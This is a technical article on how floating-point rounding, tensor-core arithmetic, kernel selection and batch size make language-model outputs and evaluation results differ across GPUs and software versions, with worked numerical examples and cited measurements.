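# Floating-point differences between hardware platforms and the reproducibility of AI evaluation and training results

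## Floating-point rounding and the kinds of reproducibility

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round off what does not fit. An AI model consists of millions or billions of these numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding them. Different chips do the additions in different orders and round at different points, so their results differ. Usually only the last digits are different, but sometimes that is enough to change what the model writes.

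Suppose a laboratory publishes a safety evaluation of a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. An outside group that runs the same weights, prompts and settings on another chip may get different answers to many of the questions, even if the laboratory reported its results accurately and the outside group made no mistake. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three open language models on four sets of maths and science questions, using three NVIDIA graphics processors (the A100, L40S and H100), identical software and no random choice of words. Depending on the model and the question set, the generated text differed on at least one pair of chips for between 31% and 100% of the questions.

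Some differences of this kind come from the prompt rather than the chip. The prompt template of one of those models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight sent the model different prompts before and after. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs that otherwise agreed, and they fixed the date before measuring anything else.

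People who call a result "reproducible" may mean any of three separate things: that two machines compute the same bits, that they output the same text, or that their results support the same conclusion.

### Number formats

A floating-point number, like a number in scientific notation, has a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a decimal version with three significant digits. In that format, 1230 is 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 is 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so it is rounded to 1.25 × 10³, or 1250, losing 3.4.

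Chips do the same in binary. One bit of each number holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range, and the remaining bits, called fraction bits, determine how closely spaced the representable values are. Three formats matter most here.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number after 1 | Largest number | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078125 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.4% |
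| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.0009765625 | 65,504 | about 0.05% |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000006% |

FP32 carries about seven significant decimal digits, FP16 about three, and BF16 two to three, according to *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026). Standard air pressure at sea level, 101,325 pascals, shows how the two 16-bit formats fail differently. It exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504. BF16 rounds it to 101,376, because BF16 values of that size are 512 apart. When Siegert converted whole weather models to 16 bits, including the physical quantities, the numbers overflowed in FP16 and lost meaningful information in BF16.

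Language models nevertheless run mostly in BF16 because it is easier to train in. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, many of them tiny, and FP16 rounds the smallest to zero unless the software scales them up first. BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so it doesn't need this scaling. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributes BF16's adoption as the standard format to this robustness. But BF16 is less precise, with only 128 values from 1 up to but not including 2, compared with 1,024 in FP16.

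### One sum in two orders

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give three numbers whose BF16 sum depends on the order of addition: 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The exact total is 1.0043. BF16 has no number between 1.0 and 1.0078125, so any result in that gap goes to the nearer end. The midpoint is 1.00390625. (BF16 cannot store 0.0016 and 0.0027 exactly either, but those errors are too small to matter here.)

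Add the two small numbers first:

- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. BF16 can hold this closely, because its numbers lie much denser near zero.
- 0.0043 + 1.0 = 1.0043. This is just above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125.

Now bring in the large number earlier:

- 0.0016 + 1.0 = 1.0016. This is below the midpoint and rounds down to 1.0, so the 0.0016 has vanished.
- 1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0027. This too is below the midpoint, and the result is 1.0.

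Both results follow the rules of the format, and neither equals 1.0043. In FP32, the two orders give the same bits for these numbers. FP16 falls in between, with the first order giving 1.00390625 and the second giving 1.0048828125, the next value FP16 can represent.

More digits make the effect smaller and rarer but don't eliminate it. Even in FP32, the other example from Yuan and colleagues, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, gives two different sums depending on the order of addition, one unit apart in the last place. This is called non-associativity. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but in floating-point arithmetic it may not, because each addition rounds its result before the next one starts.

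Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that cancel in pairs, so the true total is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of a million numbers in 64-bit format, which is far more precise than any format in the table. The total still changed, in one case by about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Even a difference this small can matter, because some of the automatic tests for CP2K, a quantum-chemistry program, have tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

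The BF16 sum above slightly overstates the effect of addition order on real chips, which often keep the running total in a wider format and round to 16 bits only at the end. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes several implementations of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the simplest implementation adds in FP32 by default, even when its inputs are in BF16. The order of addition then affects only the last digits of the total, and the final rounding usually hides the difference. Occasionally, the total is so close to the midpoint between two BF16 values that two orders of addition land on either side of it, and the rounded results differ by a full BF16 step.

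### From sums to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the layers of the model transform the list by multiplying it with matrices of weights. Every number that comes out of such a multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and every one of those sums has a reduction order, the order in which the chip adds the terms. The last matrix produces one score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

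pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Next the software picks a token. It can draw one at random according to these probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

With greedy decoding, a rounding difference can change the text only where it shifts the two leading logits relative to each other by more than the gap between them. One such place is enough to make two runs diverge. The first token at which they differ is their divergence point, and after it they continue different texts.

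Nearly all of this happens on GPUs or similar accelerators, which are chips with many cores that work at the same time. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on such a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. To add 100 numbers quickly, a kernel might give five cores twenty numbers each and then add the five subtotals. A kernel for a larger chip might split the same sum ten ways, which changes the reduction order. Tensor cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply small matrices, also add by internal rules that vary between generations. Servers usually process requests in batches to keep the chip busy, and the fastest kernel for one request is often not the fastest for thirty-two.

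### What "reproducible" can mean

The weakest kind of reproducibility is run-to-run determinism, which means that the same computation, repeated on the same machine with the same software, gives identical bits each time. It is common but not guaranteed. It fails, for example, under atomic addition, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor without fixing the order and got five different totals. When they enforced an order, all ten runs agreed. Determinism can also depend on the hardware. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of accelerators from several makers, describes an operation that gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs on AMD hardware but the same output in all 10,000 runs on other hardware.

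Generating text with a language model mostly avoids such races. Thinking Machines point out that the calculation typically contains no atomic addition, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will return exactly the same bits both times. But a user of a busy server can't control the other requests in the set, so the server looks random to that user even though every kernel on it is deterministic.

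Batch invariance closes this gap because a request then gets identical bits however many others the server processes with it. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, offers it as an optional feature, still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* defines the term to include determinism as well as independence from batch size and request order, so a system that is batch-invariant in this sense is also deterministic from run to run. A system can be deterministic from run to run without being batch-invariant, as the example of the busy server shows.

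Cross-hardware bitwise reproducibility means getting identical bits on different kinds of chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) complain that people conflate this with determinism. They trained a language model so that outsiders could recheck any step on their own machines. They reserve "determinism" for repetition on one machine in one environment, and "reproducibility" for bit-for-bit agreement across hardware, such as between a processor and a GPU or between two GPU models. A training run can give identical results every time on one GPU and still give different results on another. NVIDIA makes the same distinction in its software for long sums, which lets programmers choose no guarantee, run-to-run determinism (the default) or GPU-to-GPU determinism. For its matrix routines, NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may not give bit-identical results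 on GPUs of different architectures.

Cross-hardware reproducibility implies run-to-run determinism, because if every machine must produce the same bits, each machine must produce them on every run. It does not imply batch invariance. Two chips could match exactly on a batch of 8 and on a batch of 32, while the same request gets different bits in the two batches. Nor does batch invariance imply cross-hardware reproducibility. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, sent identical requests to one small model through the same batch-invariant server at temperature 0, first on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and then on an RTX PRO 6000. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls.

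Reproducing the same text is a weaker requirement than reproducing the same bits. Identical bits produce identical text if the software picks tokens by the same rule and, when sampling, uses the same random numbers, but the text can also match when the bits differ. When Cooper and colleagues used FP32 arithmetic instead of BF16, the gap between the two highest logits matched bit for bit across different GPUs at only 2% to 4% of positions. Yet the text differed for at most about half a percent of the questions, because the remaining differences were almost always too small to change which token ranked first.

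The last property, statistical reproducibility, concerns the conclusion: a measured result, such as an accuracy score, agrees within its stated error, whatever happens to individual answers. Identical text secures it if the scoring method is fixed, but it can also hold without identical text. In the experiment by Xu and Chen, where more than half of the token sequences changed, no configuration's accuracy moved by more than one percentage point, and all nine of the statistical verdicts that they recomputed stayed the same. That is one model on two GPUs of one architecture, and they had recomputed nine of its nineteen main results. It would be rash to expect the same everywhere, given that Yuan and colleagues saw a model's accuracy vary by up to 9% with the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. (The word "statistical" has another use in this literature. Cooper and colleagues apply it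 to methods that make differing tokens rare without ruling them out.)

Contrary to common belief, fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to 0 secures none of the five properties across platforms. A seed sets the starting point of a random-number generator, but decoding at temperature 0 is greedy and draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect on which token is chosen. Temperature 0 removes random sampling, but it does not remove differences in the logits that different chips compute. All the differences between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured arose under greedy decoding with matched seeds.

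Where software does draw random numbers, the same seed may produce different numbers on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues report that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same results in other kinds of AI models besides language models, either. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares runs of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on GPUs, ordinary processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. As its title indicates, the top prediction can differ even when the seed is the same.

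Consistent with this evidence, the developers of the main tools promise only limited reproducibility. PyTorch has a setting that replaces nondeterministic algorithms with deterministic ones where they exist, but its developers don't guarantee complete reproducibility across platforms or releases, and they caution that results may differ between a CPU and a GPU even with identical seeds. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, even the settings meant to make results repeatable do so only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

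## Why different hardware and libraries compute different bits

Several layers of hardware and software carry out each matrix multiplication in a language model, and each layer can change the bits of the result. The chip multiplies and adds small blocks of numbers, following rules built into its circuits. A library, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, divides the full multiplication into those blocks and sets the order in which their results are combined. The serving software determines the size of the multiplication by controlling how many requests the chip processes at once.

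A tensor core works through each of the long sums in the multiplication a few products at a time, adding them to a running total, c:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The result d becomes the c of the next step. For 16-bit inputs, n is 4, 8 or 16, depending on the NVIDIA chip.

### Inside a tensor core

IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, prescribes the exact result of a single addition or multiplication. It leaves the method for summing many terms to the implementer (*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, 2025). Tensor cores do not follow the standard's rule of rounding after every operation. Following it would take relatively expensive circuitry, which may not be worthwhile for AI workloads that tolerate rounding errors, according to Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor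 Cores*.

Neither NVIDIA nor AMD publishes the arithmetic rules its chips follow, so researchers have inferred them by testing the chips. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds the order of addition by placing a huge number and its negative among many equal, tiny numbers. Any tiny number the chip adds while the huge one is still in the total is lost to rounding. The final total therefore shows how many tiny numbers were added after the huge pair cancelled. Repeating the test with the pair in different positions reveals the whole order. The researchers then wrote software to imitate each instruction and compared it with the real chip on more than a million random inputs.

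For 16-bit inputs, an NVIDIA tensor core works like this:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts all the other terms to that exponent, so that their binary points line up, and cuts off everything beyond a fixed number of fraction bits.
4. It adds the shifted terms as if they were whole numbers. This step is exact, so the order of the terms within one block makes no difference.
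5. It converts the total to FP32, again by cutting off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The chip generations differ in step 3. The V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, keeps 23 fraction bits, the A100 keeps 24, and the H100 keeps 25. Suppose the running total is 1 and the tensor core adds a few tiny products to it. In both rows below, the exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number after 1.

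| Sum | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + two products of 2⁻²⁴ | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| 1 + four products of 2⁻²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

The V100 loses each tiny product to truncation before it adds the products together. The A100 keeps the larger of these tiny products, and the H100 keeps all of them.

The GPU generations also differ in how many products they add in one step. Sixteen products take four steps on a V100, two on an A100 and one on an H100, and each step ends with another truncation. So even chips that kept the same number of bits would get different results for some sums.

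Published widths for these units seem to contradict each other because researchers count different bits. Xie and colleagues count only the fraction bits. Khattak and Mikaitis also count two bits before the binary point, and they give a separate, larger figure that includes room for carries, the digits carried to the left during addition. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) cites earlier work that put the three chips at 24, 25 and 26 bits, which is consistent with counting the fraction bits plus one leading bit.

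| What the figure counts | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction bits after alignment | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Fraction bits and one leading bit | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Fraction bits and two leading bits | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| The same, with room for carries | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Products added in one step (not a width) | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The second leading bit is there because the tensor core does not normalize its products. For example, 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, which has two digits before the point in binary. A processor would normally move the point and raise the exponent by one, but the tensor core leaves the product as it is. As a result, the computed sum can depend on how a product was formed, even when its exact value is the same. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add two products of 2⁻²³ to a product of 2.25. When they formed the 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, the sum kept the small products. When they formed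 it as 1 × 2.25, which has a higher exponent, the alignment cut them off.

Earlier descriptions missed such details. Khattak and Mikaitis compared a published description of the V100 with the real chip on 100,000 random FP16 sums, and the description gave the wrong bits for 55% of them. A model built from their own earlier method was wrong for 22.5%. Their current models match the hardware on all their test inputs, which number ten million or more for some formats. No one can test every possible input, so some rare behaviour may remain undiscovered, but the basic differences between generations are well established. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the arithmetic of three NVIDIA generations exactly on an ordinary processor.

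Some chips have the same tensor-core arithmetic for 16-bit inputs. The L40S matches the A100, and the newer B200 matches the H100. The differences are larger for 8-bit inputs (FP8), which some developers use to save time and memory. The FP8 units of the L40S and H100 keep 13 fraction bits, while those of the B200 keep 25. On an H100, the result also depends on which instruction the programmer used. One kind runs on the FP8 unit, and another converts the inputs to FP16 and runs on the more precise 16-bit unit.

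### AMD's matrix cores

AMD has changed its method more radically from one generation to the next than NVIDIA has. With FP16 inputs, Khattak and colleagues found three different methods in three generations:

- The MI100 adds c and four products exactly and rounds once, to the nearest FP32 number.
- The MI250 adds the products in pairs, then adds the two subtotals, and only then adds c. It rounds after every addition.
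- The MI300 aligns and truncates eight products much as an NVIDIA chip does, but leaves c out at first. It adds c in a second step and rounds the final result to the nearest FP32 number.

When the MI300 aligns c with the products, it rounds down any value it cannot keep exactly, which moves positive numbers towards zero and negative numbers away from it. Xie and colleagues show how large the effect can be with the sum 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001, which should equal −0.000001. An NVIDIA tensor core cuts off the small term and returns 0, while the MI300 rounds it down to the nearest value it can keep at that scale and returns −0.25. Under the rules they give for the older MI250, that chip would get the sum right because the large products cancel before the small term is added. The example is extreme because it needs very large products and a small negative total, and AMD's FP8 instructions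 on the MI300 include a correction for this rounding.

In a more ordinary test, Khattak and colleagues used software models of the chips to multiply matrices in FP16 and BF16. NVIDIA's B200 had a larger error than any of the AMD chips, and its error grew as the sums got longer. They attribute this to the final step, where the B200 truncates and the AMD chips round to nearest. Truncation always errs towards zero, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

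These rules are part of the circuit, so they don't vary from run to run, and no software setting changes them. Programmers can only avoid the unit altogether, as Cooper and colleagues do in their remedy, ReproFuse. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic instructions, which are slower but follow IEEE 754 and give the same bits on every architecture.

### Fused operations, tiny numbers and approximations

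Even those ordinary instructions leave some choices open. One is whether to use fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c with a single rounding at the end, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, with three significant decimal digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in separate steps gives 0, because the product, 1.0201, is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction. The fused version subtracts before it rounds, and gives 0.0001. The standard allows both results.

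The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, often makes this choice without the programmer noticing. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, had to find where NVIDIA's compiler had merged multiplications and additions to predict a GPU's output bit for bit. In FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition from separate functions in the source code.

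Chips also handle very small numbers differently. The smallest positive number that FP16 can hold at full precision is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. Smaller numbers are called subnormal, and they have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero. NVIDIA's tensor cores and the MI300 compute with subnormal numbers, but the MI250 replaces them with zero, so it computes 2⁻²⁴ × 1 as 0. Xie and colleagues cite earlier reports that this made training unstable. The problem mostly affects FP16, because BF16 numbers become subnormal only below about 10⁻³⁸.

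The exponentials in softmax and the square roots in normalisation layers also cause differences. IEEE 754 does not fix the results of functions such as the exponential, and NVIDIA's GPUs approximate these operations with lookup tables that vary by architecture. Cankaya found that the same input always gives the same output on a given architecture, but the output can be up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. Software libraries also approximate such functions. For example, NVIDIA's library computes slightly different values from a CPU's library for the sines and cosines that many language models use to encode each token's position.

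### Kernel selection

Two chips with identical arithmetic can still produce different bits if the library gives them different kernels. A library divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one GPU core. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 1,024 by 1,024 output has 64 tiles of 128 by 128. An A100 typically has 108 cores and an H100 has 132, so many cores would be idle. The library can use them by splitting each long sum among several cores. This technique, called split-K, changes the reduction order. Whether it saves time depends on the shape of the matrices and the number of cores, so the fastest kernel on one chip may not be the fastest on another.

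cuBLAS contains many such kernels and selects one by rules that NVIDIA does not publish. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices and had to compile a catalogue of them for each GPU model.

Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through cuBLAS in FP32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven, although they have the same tensor-core arithmetic for 16-bit inputs. The H100's results differed from the L40S's on five and from the A100's on four. Where two GPUs' results differed, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Cooper and colleagues conclude that when two GPUs' results matched, cuBLAS had happened to select the same kernel for both. Kernel selection might also explain why Xu and Chen, despite using a batch-invariant server, saw different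 tokens in more than half of their calls on two GPUs of the same architecture.

Some software chooses its kernels by autotuning, timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on the same three GPUs, and it chose the same configuration on all of them for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine shapes, because two candidates were almost equally fast and small timing fluctuations changed their ranking. So a program that retunes each time it starts can produce different bits after a restart, even though each kernel is deterministic.

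The hardware may not use the number format that a user selects. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a multiplication labelled FP32 often runs on tensor cores, which first round the inputs to TF32, a format with 10 fraction bits. PyTorch has a switch to prevent this. According to Cooper and colleagues, the switch has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs, so programmers have to disable TF32 separately for each operation in those kernels.

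A software update can also replace the kernels. Cankaya ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on A100s with two versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states (the vectors of numbers that one layer passes to the next) changed by 1% to 5%, measured as the distance between the old and new vectors divided by their magnitude. A single BF16 rounding can cause a change of at most 0.4%, but the differences accumulated from layer to layer. NVIDIA's notes for cuBLAS 12.0, which came out between the two versions, list changes to the set of kernels and to the rules for choosing among them. CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical results in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled, and the notes list no new A100 kernels between those versions.

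### Batches, attention and multiple GPUs

On one machine with fixed software, the library selects the same kernel for the same matrix shape unless it retunes itself. But on a busy server the shape keeps changing. The server stacks its current requests into one matrix, with a row for each token it is processing, and adds and removes rows as requests arrive and finish.

*CoRun* (2026) illustrates the result with a kernel that sums rows of numbers. The kernel splits a single row between two cores so that neither is idle, but if there are four rows, it gives each row to one core. It therefore adds the numbers in the first row in a different order, even though the numbers are the same. In a real example, Thinking Machines multiplied one row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference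 was this large because the individual products ranged from about minus a million to plus a million and largely cancelled.

In most kernels, the size of the batch affects a request's exact result, but the request's position within the batch does not. The stream-K technique is an exception because it splits the sums differently for different parts of the output.

Attention is even more sensitive, because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token prompt processed in one piece takes four blocks. Now suppose the server has already processed 80 of the tokens and stored the results, and the kernel handles stored and new tokens separately. The 80 stored tokens take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, so the same sum has five parts instead of four. *Vosti* (2026) lists several common causes of such differences: splitting long prompts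 into chunks, reusing stored results from earlier requests, and speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together.

The choice of attention software can change the computed bits even if the server handles the prompt in the same way. A simple implementation computes the scores for all earlier tokens and then applies softmax. FlashAttention processes the tokens in blocks, keeping a running maximum and a running total. Whenever the maximum rises, it rescales what it has added so far, which introduces extra rounding.

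An operator can divide a large model among several GPUs in two ways. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer. They can each compute part of a sum before the system adds the parts, so two GPUs may produce different bits than four. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes whole layers and passes the results to the next GPU. This doesn't divide any sums, so the number of GPUs should not change the output. Cankaya ran a Mistral model this way on one, two and four A100s and found no difference in the output.

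### Random thread order or batch size?

When a GPU uses atomic addition, thousands of parallel threads add their results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. This is a common explanation for the variation in language-model outputs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues used atomic addition to sum lists of a million numbers on GPUs, 10,000 times for each list, and the totals varied from run to run. They also found that the sums in graph neural networks, which are common in chemistry, are among the operations most affected.

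In 2025 Thinking Machines argued that language models give different answers to the same prompt because the batch size varies with the number of other users, not because atomic additions happen in a varying order. They multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, although the GPU was running many threads in parallel. Text generation can usually do without atomic addition because there are enough rows to keep every core busy with its own sums. If there are not, the kernel can split the sums and then add the subtotals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. Some training kernels still use atomic additions because avoiding them there would slow the computation more.

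To test this, they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

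This is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation, but it doesn't rule out the older explanation, because kernels that always add in the same order would also remove any effect of atomic additions. To rule that out, one has to run the ordinary kernels at a constant batch size and see whether the bits still vary.

Cankaya did this in 2026 on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using unmodified versions of vLLM and of Hugging Face Transformers, another popular program for running models, with the special settings for determinism off. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' internal numbers and the logarithms of their token probabilities as well as the text. In comparisons of generated text, both runs had to process the same tokens regardless of what the model would have chosen, because one differing token would have changed everything after it.

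Repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format, the division among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The only exceptions were among models that store their weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers to save memory. The software has to convert these integers back during the calculation. For one such version of Qwen 3 8B, vLLM offers two kernels, marlin and exllama. Repeated runs were identical with marlin but differed with exllama, and Cankaya found atomic additions in exllama's source code. A similar conversion step caused runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger model, to vary.

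Both explanations are correct, but for different software. Random thread order matters where a kernel uses atomic additions, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes as uncommon when current language models generate text. For most users of a shared server, batch size is the more likely cause, and *LLM-42* (2026) agrees. When two kinds of chip process the same batch, differences come from the chips' arithmetic and from kernel selection, which neither explanation covers. *DiFR* (2025) lists GPU architecture, CUDA version and kernel implementation as causes besides batch size.

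### Which changes matter most

Cankaya also changed one condition at a time to see which of them affected the bits.

| What changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Another A100 of the same type, from a different cloud provider | None |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 on an A100 | Hidden states changed by 1% to 5% |
| Whole layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
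| Content of the other requests in the batch | None |
| Number of other requests in the batch | Usually a change, with exceptions |

The first row rules out manufacturing differences between individual chips as a cause. The last row has exceptions because different batch sizes sometimes lead to the same kernel. Batch size made no difference while the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because such prompts already fill the GPU and the library does not need to change its kernel when more requests arrive. When the model was generating text one token at a time, neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer.

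Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by the size of the numerical difference they produce. Number format and precision come first, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU model. Batch size, the number of GPUs that share each layer, and whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text come last. The effects roughly add up, so the results of two servers that differ in several of these ways will usually be further apart than those of two that differ in one. The ranking covers only NVIDIA GPUs and might differ for AMD GPUs, whose arithmetic changes more between generations. It also doesn't account for how often each cause occurs. An operator may keep the same GPUs and attention software for months, while the batch size can change with every token.

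## How rounding differences change model outputs and benchmark scores

Most rounding differences never reach the text, because the leading token is usually well ahead of the others. The exceptions are near-ties.

### From a near-tie to a different text

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which one model, running in BF16 with greedy decoding, produced two different answers to the same question under two hardware configurations. The answers were identical up to a certain token. For the next token, the two runs computed these probabilities:

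| Candidate token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". Even if all later arithmetic had been exact, the two texts would not have converged again.

A small error caused this change. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, and probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% imply a gap of about 0.125. In the second run, the gap was almost zero. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if both logits were in that range, moving one of them to the next BF16 number would explain the whole change.

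Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for such a flip. Suppose ℓ₁ is the highest logit in one run and ℓₖ is the logit of some other token. In a second run, the two logits change by δ₁ and δₖ. Token k overtakes the leader if

δₖ − δ₁ > ℓ₁ − ℓₖ

The effect of rounding errors in two logits depends on how large the difference between the errors is compared with the gap between the logits. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large it is.

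One experiment ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths questions in BF16 and then in FP16 on the same GPU. Changing the number format causes a larger disturbance than changing the order of addition, but it works in the same way. The two outputs diverged on 59 questions. At the points of divergence, the median gap between the two leading logits was zero, because in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 had rounded both logits to the same number. In the outputs that agreed, the median gap at comparable positions was 5.9. The error that had built up over the model's 22 layers was about the same size in both groups, so whether the text changed depended on how close the two leading logits were. Digits were eight times over-represented among the flipped tokens, which is a problem for a maths test.

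Cooper and colleagues measured how common near-ties are across 2.6 million token positions from three models. The median gap between the top two tokens' logits was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. At a gap of 4, the top token is about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Switching to another type of GPU in BF16 typically changed the gap by 0.063.

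These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how often texts diverge. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x is about ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17. If the change in the gap is Δ, the chance of a flip at any one token is about

p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

The factor of one half accounts for changes in the other direction, which widen the gap. With ρ = 0.1 and |Δ| = 0.063, p is about 0.003, or roughly one flip every 300 tokens. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which is 61% for 300 tokens and 96% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation with the full range of measured changes instead of a single typical value. Their predicted divergence rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones, which is close given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

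In the BF16 runs, when the outputs from two GPUs diverged, they did so after 65 to 208 tokens on average. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, may produce thousands of tokens, so its text almost always diverges somewhere. The formula also implies that making errors ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them.

### Why middling probabilities change most

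Rounding also affects random sampling, because it changes the probabilities from which the software draws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these changes on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16. They ran each test question 50 times, each time in a batch with different randomly chosen questions. For each candidate token, they recorded the range of its probability across the 50 runs, stopping at the first token where any run diverged.

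Of the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01%, while about 1% had probabilities that varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the large variations were in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 were stable.

The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two candidates, a small change in the gap between their logits changes either one's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. The typical change of 0.063 that Cooper and colleagues report would move a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points.

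The variation was nearly the same on all four chips and across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in sensitivity mainly because some make more confident predictions or write shorter answers. But they compared runs on the same chip, so their results don't show how much a Huawei chip's output differs from an NVIDIA chip's for the same batch.

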